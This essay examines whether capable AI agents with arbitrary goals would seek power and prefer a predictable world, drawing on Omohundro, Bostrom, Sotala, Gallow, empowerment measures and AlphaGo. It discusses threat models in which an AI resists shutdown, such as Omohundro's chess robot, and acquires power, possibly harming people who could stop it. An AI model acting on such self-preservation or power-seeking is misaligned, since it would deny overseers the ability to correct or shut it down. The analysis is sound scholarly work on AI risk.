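# Do power-seeking agents prefer a predictable world?

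## What power, control and predictability mean

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is a system that has goals and chooses the actions it expects to further them. Many researchers argue that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any goals would seek power, because power would help it achieve them. One would naturally expect such an agent to prefer a predictable world too, since plans work better when the agent can foresee the results of its actions. In *Simplifying the environment* (2016), the researcher Kaj Sotala proposed a similar idea, that agents with very different goals would all have reason to simplify their surroundings, making them more predictable in a way that suits those goals.

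An agent can predict an event without having the power to change it. Astronomers, for example, can predict an eclipse centuries in advance but cannot prevent it. This difference matters for the argument that AI systems would seek control over people. An agent that needed to determine what people do would have a reason to constrain them, but if it only needed to predict their behavior, it could study them and otherwise leave them alone.

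Control is how much an agent's choice determines which outcome occurs. Power is the range of outcomes, or of probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent can bring about. A working light switch gives its user complete control over one lamp but very little power. Predictability is how little uncertainty there is about what will happen, and it always depends on who is predicting.

### Instrumental convergence

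The expectation that AI systems would seek power rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals (things they value for their own sake) would find many of the same means useful. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so by its own standard a shutdown is very bad, and it would act to prevent one. It would also gather space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

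The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis. He argued that attaining some instrumental values makes an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called these values convergent. His main examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He does not list predictable surroundings; the closest thing he discusses is information, which he treats under cognitive enhancement.

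Neither author emphasized the word "power". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts most of the proposed means as forms of power, since survival, resources and information all add to what an agent can achieve. Tarsney also sets out the further steps from pursuing power to catastrophe. Intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, and developers cannot be very confident that they have trained a default tendency out of an agent before they deploy it. If the agent also had superhuman abilities, its pursuit of power might well succeed, and the best means to power might include harming people who could threaten it.

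Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the thesis runs separate claims together. Power may be useful to many agents that don't pursue it, and agents that do pursue it may not go to catastrophic lengths to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The same distinctions apply to predictability. Even if a predictable world suited almost every goal, it would take a further argument to show that agents would work to bring one about, and another to show that they would do so at people's expense.

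The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* notes that a means is not convergent just because it beats doing nothing, since there may be better alternatives. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. Similarly, an agent could make the world easier to predict by simplifying it, but it could also learn more about the world as it is, which may often take fewer resources.

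### Expected utility and risk

Most of these arguments assume that agents maximize expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the act is to lead to each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without the umbrella has 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

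Certainty has no value of its own in this calculation. A fair coin toss between utilities of 0 and 10 is as good as a sure 5. But a walker with a perfect forecast would take the umbrella on wet days and leave it at home on dry ones, for an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. The forecast adds 2, even though it gives no control over the rain, because the walker can act on it. More generally, Bostrom notes in a footnote that in the standard models, information that will never affect any of an agent's decisions has zero value to that agent.

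People are often risk-averse, meaning they prefer gambles whose results are less spread out. An expected utility maximizer can be risk-averse about money or coffee if each further unit adds less utility than the one before. The encyclopedia entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who would both choose one cup over a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but is reluctant to give up a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory can represent the cautious drinker only by wrongly treating the second cup as less enjoyable. Some philosophers therefore let agents give extra weight to worse outcomes, and such an agent can value certainty in itself.

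### Three things called predictability

A predictable world may mean one in which little uncertainty remains about the outcome. How much uncertainty remains depends on what one is trying to predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) point out in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that a weaker player facing a strong chess program cannot foresee its exact next move but can predict with very high confidence how the game will end. To foresee every move, the player would have to be as good at chess as the program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, makes a similar observation about Garry Kasparov in *Belief in Intelligence*. Yudkowsky would guess the same move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, because he can only guess the best move he can find himself. If he believes that Kasparov is the stronger player, that belief has to show in the result he expects. Bostrom similarly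 warns that an agent may have convergent instrumental reasons, and recognize them, and still act in ways that nobody foresaw.

Predictability given action is how little uncertainty about the outcome remains once the agent has chosen what to do. For example, a driver at a fork in the road knows where each turn of the wheel will lead, because the car responds reliably. A bystander who does not know the driver's destination still cannot tell which way the car will go.

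A world may also be predictable in the sense that an agent with limited memory and time can compute what will happen in it. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and the players' moves determine every later position, yet no player can work through every possible game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general problem that an agent that is part of its world must rely on models that fit inside that world. Predictability in this sense depends on the agent's computing power, and chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, makes long forecasts harder still. An agent without enough computing power to predict its world can simplify the world or acquire more computers, which is a form of the resource acquisition already on Bostrom's list.

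### Entropy and empowerment

Information theory supplies a measure of uncertainty about outcomes. If S is the later state of the world and p(s) is the probability of each possible state, the entropy of S, in bits, is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a toss that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(S|A) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, for someone who knows the agent's action A. A low H(S) means the outcome is predictable, and a low H(S|A) means it is predictable given the action. Neither quantity accounts for the computation a prediction would need.

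Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use these quantities to measure control. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about the later state of the world:

empowerment = maximum over p(a) of [H(S) − H(S|A)]

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and the maximum is over all such distributions. The distribution that achieves the maximum is used to measure what the agent could do, not to predict what it will do.

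High empowerment requires a large H(S) and a small H(S|A). Many outcomes must be possible before the agent chooses an action, but the outcome must be predictable given that action.

Salge and colleagues show that in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze can step in four directions or stand still. Five such moves give 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences, but on an open floor these lead to only 61 different squares, so empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. An agent walled into a single square has the same 3,125 sequences, but its empowerment is zero because they all leave it in that square. Empowerment does not depend on how good the reachable states are, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a measure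 of possibility, as opposed to actual reward.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose a lever turns a lamp on or off, and an electrician has chosen at random which position is on. An agent that can see the wiring has 1 bit of empowerment, while one that cannot see it has zero, because as far as it knows, either position is equally likely to light the lamp. Salge and colleagues give the general result that an agent able to tell which situation it is in has, on average, at least as much empowerment as one that is not. The agent must also be able to perceive its effects, because their definition takes S to be the later state of the agent's own sensors.

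Beliefs can be wrong as well as incomplete. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which depends on how the world responds to the agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, which depends on how the agent believes the world responds. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected crossing button, believing it works, has subjective empowerment but no objective empowerment.

Most early calculations of empowerment assumed that the agent fixes a whole series of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets each action depend on what has happened so far. This can raise empowerment because an agent that sees an early step go wrong can correct for it.

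### Four worlds with two outcomes

A small example shows how power, control and predictability differ. Suppose the world will end up in one of two states, X or Y, and the agent has a lever with a position for each. In the fixed world, X occurs whatever the agent does. In the coin-toss world, a fair coin decides the state and the lever does nothing. A perfect lever always produces the state the agent selects, and an imperfect lever does so 90% of the time.

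| World | Uncertainty about the outcome (bits) | Uncertainty given the action (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Average best attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Perfect lever | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Imperfect lever (90%) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The entropies are for an agent that selects each position half the time, which maximizes empowerment for both levers. In the fixed world and the coin-toss world, empowerment is zero however the agent chooses.

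The last column shows what each world is worth to an agent whose goals are unknown. Tarsney models this ignorance by drawing utilities at random from a distribution that favours no outcome and leaves every assignment of utilities possible. In the simplest case, the utilities of X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that both fall below x is x², so the larger of the two has density 2x and an average of ∫₀¹ 2x² dx = 2/3. The two utilities add up to 1 on average, so the smaller averages 1/3.

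In the fixed world the agent gets the utility of X, which averages 1/2. With the coin it gets the better state half the time and the worse state half the time, which also averages 1/2. With a perfect lever it always gets the better state, which averages 2/3. The worse state averages 1/3, so with the imperfect lever the agent averages 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63.

So the fixed world and the coin toss tie on average, although one is perfectly predictable and the other is as unpredictable as a world with two outcomes can be. Predictability without control has no value on average here. An agent that prefers X is better off in the fixed world and one that prefers Y is better off with the coin, but random goals are equally likely to favor either outcome. Knowing the result of the toss in advance would not help, because this agent, unlike the walker with the forecast, cannot usefully act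 on it.

The perfect lever is worth more than either, but an outsider who knows nothing about the agent's goals has one full bit of uncertainty about its outcome, the same as for the coin toss. Utility does not rise in proportion to empowerment. The imperfect lever has about half the empowerment of the perfect lever but keeps four fifths of the gain in utility, 0.133 out of 0.167. A lever that produced the wrong state 90% of the time would be just as useful as the imperfect lever if the agent knew about the fault, because the agent could select the state it did not want.

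The tie between the fixed world and the coin toss depends on expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative from the philosopher Lara Buchak. In it, an agent facing two possible results starts with the value of the worse one and adds a fraction r(p) of the difference between them, where p is the probability of the better result. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², so for a coin toss r(1/2) = 1/4. The coin toss is then worth 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 5/12 on average (about 0.42), while the fixed world is still worth 1/2. Such an agent would, on average, give up some utility to live in a world it could foresee, even if it could change nothing there.

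## The case that agents will simplify their surroundings

An ordinary expected utility maximizer, unlike Buchak's cautious agent, gains nothing from foreseeing events that it cannot act on. It may still prefer a predictable world if planning takes a lot of resources. The lever example assumed that planning takes none, but real agents need time, energy and hardware to plan. In *Simplifying the environment*, Sotala argues that this need gives almost any agent a reason to simplify its surroundings.

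The world is harder to predict when more of its parts interact. Sotala's example is Go, a board game in which players place stones on a grid to surround territory. Go is harder than chess because it offers more moves and because a single stone can affect the whole game. An agent in simpler surroundings could choose its actions with less computation and use the computation it saved for whatever it wanted. Because nearly every goal takes some planning, Sotala proposes simplification as a convergent instrumental goal.

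### How much planning a simpler world saves

Suppose an agent plans by checking every possible sequence of moves. With 20 options per move, looking six moves ahead means checking 20⁶ = 64 million sequences. With 10 options, it means checking 10⁶ = 1 million. Halving the options cuts the work by a factor of 64, or lets the agent look almost eight moves ahead with the same amount of work. Go is much harder to search this way. ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol* gives 361 opening moves for Black and 360 replies for White, which makes 129,960 positions after one round of a game that lasts 200 to 240 moves.

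Interaction between parts has a similar effect. If a room has 20 on/off switches and each runs only its own lamp, an agent can find the best setting in 40 trials by testing both positions of each switch. If any switch can change what the others do, the agent may have to try all 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million. Rewiring the room so that the switches work independently would cut the search back to 40 trials while keeping all 20 switches. Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* describes the same saving for designers. When the environment obeys some constraint, a designer can replace a mechanism with a more efficient one that behaves in the same way.

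Standard decision theory leaves out these savings because it ignores the computation an agent has to do. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) includes that computation when calculating expected utility. In one of its examples, a secret worth $1,000,000 is in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try only 2²⁰ combinations. Its chance of success is about one in a million, so trying is worth about 95 cents. If someone tells the agent the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and is sure to get the secret. In the standard theory those digits are worthless, because they carry no information about the secret.

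A shorter combination or a computer a million times faster would have helped as much as the hint. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) makes the general point that buying a more powerful computer can raise expected utility.

Simplifying can leave the agent worse off. With utilities drawn at random as in the lever example, the best of n outcomes averages n/(n + 1), so an agent that discards 10 of its 20 options at random lowers its expected best outcome from 0.95 to 0.91. It avoids this loss if it restricts only what others can do. Suppose another person makes three of the six moves, and the agent leaves that person only one possible reply each time. The number of lines falls from 64 million to 20³ = 8,000. This version of the argument is the most worrying for people, because they are among the things that make the world hard to predict. But an accurate forecast of the person's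 replies would shorten the search just as much.

### Agents that stabilize their environments

AI researchers had studied a similar idea two decades earlier. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, asked what it would mean for an agent to impose order on its surroundings to improve its own learning. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, observed that planning research usually assumed that agents exploit regularities they find in the world. An agent that stays in the same world for a long time can also create and maintain regularities.

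Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995) distinguished six kinds of stability in *The Stabilization of Environments*, which Sotala quotes at length. Most of their examples come from everyday life.

| Kind of stability | Example | Effort it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Socks are always in the same drawer | Searching for them |
| Schedule | Dinner is at the same time every day | Planning the day around a moving meal |
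| Resource availability | Supplies for a common task are always in stock | Checking before each use |
| Satisfaction | A resident checks the mail on the way into the building | Planning a separate trip |
| Plan use | A traveller always takes the latest convenient flights to and from conferences | Studying each conference's program |
| Cues | A paper that needs review lies on the desk | Remembering to read it |

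Very little of this requires power over other people. The mail and flight habits change only the agent's own behavior, and in most homes the drawer and the desk need no one else's cooperation. A fixed meeting depends on others, though they may want the same regularity. These examples support the claim that planners benefit from stability, but it would take a separate argument to show that planners would seek control over a society.

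Lee, Flack and Krakauer (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction*, calculated when organisms do better by stabilizing their surroundings than by maintaining a larger brain. In their model, a resource is more common on either the left or the right, and the better side switches with probability 1/τ at each step. The organism takes noisy samples and averages them over the length of its memory. A longer memory averages out more noise but takes longer to adjust after a switch. For slowly changing environments, the best memory length grows in proportion to √τ, and the mismatch between the organism's behavior and the environment shrinks in proportion to 1/√τ. If the environment changes four times more slowly, the best memory is about twice as long and the mismatch is about half as large.

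Some organisms in the model can also slow the switching. Lee and colleagues add up the mismatch and weighted penalties for complex memory, stabilization and precise sensing. Organisms that stabilize do well when the penalty for complex memory is high, and lose their advantage when the penalty for stabilizing is high. They also face free riders, which enjoy the calmer environment without helping to stabilize it. Stabilizing can therefore survive competition only if the organisms that do it keep the benefits to themselves, as animals do when they hide food. This condition matters in evolution because organisms have to outdo their competitors, but an AI system that merely wanted to save computation would lose nothing if others saved some too.

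A stable layer can allow more complexity elsewhere. Lee and colleagues describe pigtailed macaques, whose fights settle into a slowly changing ranking of social power. The ranking makes conflict easier to manage, which lets individuals build more varied relationships. Sotala gives the human example of programmers, who build layers of abstraction that hide the details beneath them. Each new layer adds to the total detail but leaves the programmer with less to think about. An agent that wanted a world that was easy to plan in would often build stable layers like these. Destroying what is already there might not help it because, as Sotala notes, the result could be an environment that nobody has studied.

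### Insurance and the status quo

Sotala also gives the example of insurance, which people buy to avoid unpredictable losses even when they expect to lose money on the policy. A commenter on the post replied that risk aversion is enough to explain this. For example, a homeowner might have $400,000, a utility equal to the square root of wealth, and a 1% chance of a fire that would leave $100,000. The expected loss is $3,000, but the homeowner would pay up to $3,990 for full insurance. This calculation doesn't depend on how hard it is to plan. The policy does make the homeowner's finances more predictable, which the commenter accepted as a possible side benefit, but it doesn't make the fire easier to predict.

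The commenter explained status quo bias, people's tendency to stick with what they have, in the same way. If conditions are tolerable, a change may be more likely to hurt than to help. Limited computation is a serious alternative explanation. Halpern and Pass discuss a finding by the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser that Harvard professors who already had a health plan chose a newly offered one much less often than new professors did. A person with a satisfactory plan may reasonably decide that the others are not worth the effort of studying. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found that the bias was sometimes stronger when there were more alternatives. Limited computation can explain this, because more alternatives take more work to compare. It is harder to see why more alternatives would make a familiar option safer.

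Halpern and Pass give another case in which the difficulty of thinking makes someone look cautious. A person can win $1,000 by correctly stating whether a number is prime, lose $1,000 by getting it wrong, or pass and receive $1. Someone who cannot do the calculation and thinks both answers equally likely would gain $0 on average by guessing, and so should pass even if they don't mind risk. With a computer, the same person should answer. But neither this person nor the professors make the world simpler, since the number and the list of health plans stay the same.

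Sotala also gives the example of buildings with controlled temperatures, which do involve changing the world. But a house held at −30°C would be as predictable as one held at 20°C, and people prefer 20°C because it is comfortable. The predictability comes with control over something they already care about.

### AlphaGo's narrow wins

Sotala's only example from AI was AlphaGo, a Go program made by Google's DeepMind. Sotala suggested that such programs give up points to make the rest of the game easier to compute. When the commenter asked whether anyone had observed this, Sotala said that people gave it as the reason for AlphaGo's narrow wins, but could offer no source fit for a formal citation.

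In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis told reporters that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning, not its margin. It therefore takes what it estimates to be "the most certain path to victory, with less risk". So AlphaGo gave up points for a safer win, but Hassabis did not say that it did so to save computation.

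The program's goal explains the trade without any such saving. If only winning counts, a 95% chance of winning by half a point is better than a 90% chance of winning by 30 points. A program that maximizes its chance of winning should prefer less uncertainty when it is ahead and more when it is behind. Suppose the final margin follows a bell curve. A player who expects to win by 5 points wins 69% of the time if the standard deviation is 10, and 84% if it is 5. For a player who expects to lose by 5, the same reduction in standard deviation lowers the chance of winning from 31% to 16%.

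Some of the lost points did not make a win any safer. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace AlphaGo's weak endgame moves to its reward, which distinguished only wins from losses. They model the chance of winning as 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the expected lead in points and β is higher when that lead is more certain. With β = 1, giving up three points in an even game lowers the chance of winning from 50% to about 5%. Giving up three points from a lead of 10 lowers it only from 99.995% to 99.91%, so a program that ranks moves by this chance alone would score a careless move almost the same as a good one.

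If limited computation caused the narrow wins, changing the reward should not change the behavior much. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) describes a program with nearly the same design as AlphaGo's successor, trained to predict the score difference on a small board. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to extend its margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and it played so aggressively that it lost. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) had already described this problem: when a program maximizes score, a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. However, the score-trained program was weak, losing 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, so some of its recklessness may have come from bad judgment rather than its reward. KataGo, the program in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019),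 is rewarded for both winning and score, but the value of extra points levels off, so it has little reason to chase large but unlikely gains.

AlphaGo did not generally seek simple positions, either. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes how it left corners unsettled that the textbook sequence would have settled, which kept two ways to continue later. It also made exchanges that gave up something certain for an uncertain gain, which human players usually avoid. Its narrow wins are good evidence that the choice of goal can make an agent cautious, but almost no evidence of a drive to simplify.

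### Cheaper computation and the drive for efficiency

A drive to simplify that comes from the cost of computation should weaken as computation gets cheaper, but only for easy problems. If checking a billion lines costs a dollar, cutting 64 million lines to 1 million saves about six cents, and almost any effort to change the world would cost more. Looking 12 moves ahead, however, would cost about $4.1 million with 20 options per move and $1,000 with 10. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, those costs would fall to about $4,100 and $1. The agent might then plan further ahead, but for the original price it could add only 2.3 moves with 20 options, or three with 10.

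Better search methods can provide the same relief. As Morandin and colleagues explain, programs like AlphaGo use a neural network to assign a probability to each possible move, then concentrate the search on the promising ones instead of checking every line of play. A program that learns to ignore half of the moves gets the benefit of a smaller game without changing the board.

Stability would still have some value to an agent with imperfect senses even if computation used no resources. In the model of Lee and colleagues, an organism whose memory uses no resources still has a mismatch with its environment. This mismatch falls as the world slows down, because the organism can average more samples before the environment next switches. More precise senses would also reduce the mismatch, so the agent would again have to compare the resources needed to change the world with those needed to observe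 it better.

The commenter on *Simplifying the environment* suggested that the drive to simplify belongs under a broader drive for efficiency. Sotala had already said that it might be part of cognitive enhancement or resource acquisition, which seems right. In Halpern and Pass's framework, using more computation can lower an agent's utility, so an agent can have reason to simplify without valuing simplicity for itself. An agent that did value simplicity for itself would keep simplifying even where forecasting took less effort. An efficient agent would organize a kitchen it used every day, but it would buy a map if it had to cross a city only once.

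## Why random goals favour choices that leave less to chance

An agent has less reason to simplify its surroundings when computation is more plentiful, but it may also tend towards predictable choices for reasons unrelated to computation. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow (2024) asked what an observer who knew nothing about an agent's goals could predict about it, assuming it maximizes expected utility. He found that when there are three or more acts to choose from, the agent is somewhat more likely to pick one that leaves less to chance, meaning one whose outcome is easier to predict once the act is known.

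Gallow calls an act convergent if the agent chooses it with a probability above 1/n, where n is the number of acts available. This is a low bar. With three acts available, an act with a 35% chance of being chosen would qualify, even though the agent would probably choose something else.

### Drawing an agent's goals at random

In Gallow's model, an agent chooses once between several acts, knowing how likely each act is to lead to each possible outcome. Its goals are represented by the utility it assigns to each outcome. An observer who does not know these utilities treats them as random draws that meet three conditions. Every outcome has the same average utility, a utility is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and learning the utility of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Gallow bases these conditions on Bostrom's claim that an intelligent agent could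 have any final goal, which gives the observer no reason to expect some goals over others.

The results also depend on how finely the model describes outcomes. Suppose an agent can set a lever to X, set it to Y, or let a fair coin decide. If the only outcomes are X and Y, the coin's expected utility is the average of the two, so it can't exceed that of the better setting. But an agent might also care how the lever was set, which gives four outcomes: X by choice, Y by choice, X by coin and Y by coin. If their utilities are independent and follow the same bell curve (a normal distribution), the coin is the best choice for about 30% of random goals, and each lever setting is best for about 35%.

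Gallow calls the coarse version a small-world decision and the fine version a grand-world decision. He uses grand-world decisions because real agents can care about what they do as well as about the results. For example, an AI system that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to take power from people, and we should not rule out that preference in advance. In a grand-world decision, each outcome includes the act that led to it, so two different acts cannot lead to the same outcome.

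### Even odds between any two acts

Proposition 3 in Gallow's paper is that for any two acts, random goals are equally likely to favour either one. This holds no matter how predictable the acts are, in both small and grand worlds.

The proof pairs each possible goal with its mirror image. Suppose utilities average 5, act A is certain to lead to one outcome, and act B is a coin toss between two others. If a goal assigns 8 to A's outcome and 6 and 2 to B's, then A is worth 8 and B is worth 4. Reflecting each utility around 5 changes these to 2 for A's outcome and 4 and 8 for B's, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 6. The reflected goal is as likely as the original and always reverses the preference. Gallow's appendix gives a sound, more technical version of this argument.

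In the earlier lever example, the fixed world and the coin toss tied in the same way. If an agent with unknown goals had to choose between a predictable act and an unpredictable one, an observer could do no better than guess which it would choose.

### Why a wider spread helps among three acts

The tie breaks when there are at least three acts. If utilities are independent and follow the same bell curve, an act in a grand-world decision is then more likely to be best the less it leaves to chance (Proposition 4).

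Let P(w) be the probability of outcome w if the agent does act A. Across random goals, every act has the same average expected utility. What differs is how widely the expected utility varies from goal to goal. If each outcome's utility has standard deviation σ, the variance of A's expected utility is σ² times the sum of the squared probabilities, so

spread of A = σ √(Σ P(w)²)

An act with one certain outcome has a spread of σ, while an act with k equally likely outcomes has a spread of σ/√k, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel out. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by summing the squared probabilities of its outcomes.

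For acts with equally likely outcomes, each extra bit of entropy divides the spread by √2. For other acts, entropy and Gallow's measure can give different rankings. Suppose an act has a 50% chance of one particular outcome and otherwise leads to one of about a million equally likely ones. It has 11 bits of entropy, compared with 3 bits for an act with eight equally likely outcomes. But its spread is larger (0.50σ against 0.35σ), so it leaves less to chance by Gallow's measure.

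An act whose expected utility varies widely across random goals still beats any single rival half the time. But it is more likely to beat all its rivals at once, or lose to all of them, because its expected utility is more often very high or very low.

Suppose an agent chooses between acts with one, two and three possible outcomes. The outcomes of each act are equally likely, and the acts share none of them. With σ = 1, the spreads are 1, 0.707 and 0.577. For three independent bell curves with the same average and spreads s₁, s₂ and s₃, the chance that the first is highest is

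1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, where r = s₁² / √((s₁² + s₂²)(s₁² + s₃²))

The act with one outcome has r = 1/√2. The arcsine of r is π/4, so the act's chance of being best is 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375. The same formula gives the rest of the table.

| Possible outcomes of the act | Spread | Chance of being best | Chance of being in the middle | Chance of being worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
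| Two | 0.707 | 0.324 | 0.352 | 0.324 |
| Three | 0.577 | 0.301 | 0.398 | 0.301 |

The most predictable act is the most likely to be best and also the most likely to be worst. Gallow gives an example of three acts whose chances of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

His proof of Proposition 4 contains a mistake. He writes the chance that act 1 is best as

∫ φ(x) Φ(x s₁/s₂) Φ(x s₁/s₃) … dx

Here x is how far act 1's expected utility lies above the average, measured in units of its spread. φ(x) is the bell curve, and each Φ is the chance that one rival falls below act 1. A larger s₁ raises each Φ where x is positive but lowers it where x is negative, so Gallow's argument that a larger s₁ raises every Φ and therefore the integral fails. If his argument worked, it would also show that, of two acts, the one with the wider spread is more likely to be better, which contradicts Proposition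 3.

The proposition itself is true for three or more acts. The proof can be repaired by pairing each positive x with −x, which is equally likely. With two rivals, let p and q be their chances of falling below act 1 at x, both above one half. At −x these chances are 1 − p and 1 − q. Act 1's chances of beating both rivals then add up to pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rises with p at the positive rate 2q − 1. A wider spread therefore adds more to act 1's chance of beating both rivals when act 1 turns out well than it takes away when act 1 turns out badly. The same reasoning covers more than two rivals. With only one rival, the sum is p + (1 − p) = 1 whatever the spread, which is the tie in Proposition 3.

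### How likely any one act can be

By Proposition 5, every act in a grand-world decision with n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. To be best, an act has to beat n − 1 rivals, and it has a 50% chance of beating each one. If these wins were independent, the chance of all of them would be exactly 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. But beating one rival is evidence that the act's expected utility is high, which makes it more likely to beat the others. The proof is sound, and it does not rely on the bell curve.

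Proposition 3 also implies that, in Gallow's model, no act in a one-off decision is more likely than not to be chosen, however predictable it is. To be chosen, an act must beat every rival, and it has only a 50% chance of beating any given one.

Acts can come close to both limits. If one act has a certain outcome and two others each have a vast number of possible outcomes, the certain act has close to a 50% chance of being best, and the others have close to 25% each. The effect can be larger with more acts. With ten certain acts and one extremely unpredictable one, the agent would choose the unpredictable act about 0.1% of the time and each of the others about 10% of the time. So the bias towards predictability can be large, but only when acts differ a lot in how much they leave to chance.

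Even a strong bias towards acts that leave less to chance may be little help in predicting what the agent will do. Suppose it has one act with a certain outcome and nine acts with four equally likely outcomes each. The certain act is best about 24% of the time and each of the others about 8.5% of the time. The agent is nearly three times as likely to choose the certain act as any other single act, but there is still a 76% chance that it will choose one of the less predictable ones. Gallow compares this to people's liking for round numbers. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

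Jeremy Gillen raised a related problem in the comments on *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow's online draft of the paper. Gillen imagined an agent choosing between plans of a million steps each. Any two of these plans may be equally likely to be preferred, and yet almost all of the best plans might begin by improving the agent's technology. One kind of plan can therefore be favoured even when no particular plan is. Gallow had already accepted that an early step is more likely to be chosen if more plans include it. This is a separate bias towards keeping choices open, and it can work against the bias towards predictability.

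### What predictability is worth to the agent

Averaged over random goals, the predictable act is worth exactly as much as the unpredictable ones, so the bias towards it does not come from a liking for certainty. An agent picks the predictable act only when it happens to like the outcome. An observer should expect agents to pick that act more often, but that bias gives an agent no reason to make the world more predictable.

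An agent does benefit from having predictable acts available, because it can turn them down. With σ = 1, if it can choose between two acts with certain outcomes, the better one is worth 0.56 above the average. If one act has a vast number of possible outcomes, the better one is worth only 0.40 above. The perfect lever was worth more than the coin toss for the same reason.

The result also does not show that the agent would pursue the means on Bostrom's list. Gallow points out that an agent that improves its own intelligence may not know what it will choose afterwards, so improving itself could leave more to chance than doing nothing.

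### Other ways to model unknown goals

The bell curve is the least important of Gallow's assumptions in the three-act example. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the lever example, the acts with one, two and three outcomes are best with probability 0.394, 0.315 and 0.292, a slightly stronger tilt than the bell curve gives. Very extreme utilities would weaken the tilt. In a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no average, the mean of several draws varies as widely as a single draw, so the three acts would be equally likely to be best. Gallow's conditions exclude that distribution but allow others that come close to it.

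Independence is harder to defend. Another commenter on the draft objected that we should expect agents to value similar outcomes similarly. Suppose the act with one certain outcome takes the agent to a beach, where the wind will leave the sand in one of nine equally likely patterns. If each pattern counts as a separate outcome with its own independent utility, the act's spread falls from 1 to 1/3, and the act that was the most likely of the three to be best becomes the least likely. This would make sense only if the agent cared as much about patterns in the sand as about anything else.

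Commenters suggested drawing utilities from a Gaussian process instead, a random function that can give similar outcomes similar values. Proposition 3 still holds in this model if every outcome has the same average utility. The squared spread of an act becomes

Σ Σ P(w) P(v) K(w, v)

where the sums run over every pair of its outcomes w and v, and K(w, v) is the covariance of their utilities, which is high for outcomes that agents tend to value alike. An act can now have many possible outcomes and still have a wide spread, as long as those outcomes are similar. If the utilities of an act's possible outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, the chances in the three-act example become 0.336, 0.333 and 0.331, which is almost a tie.

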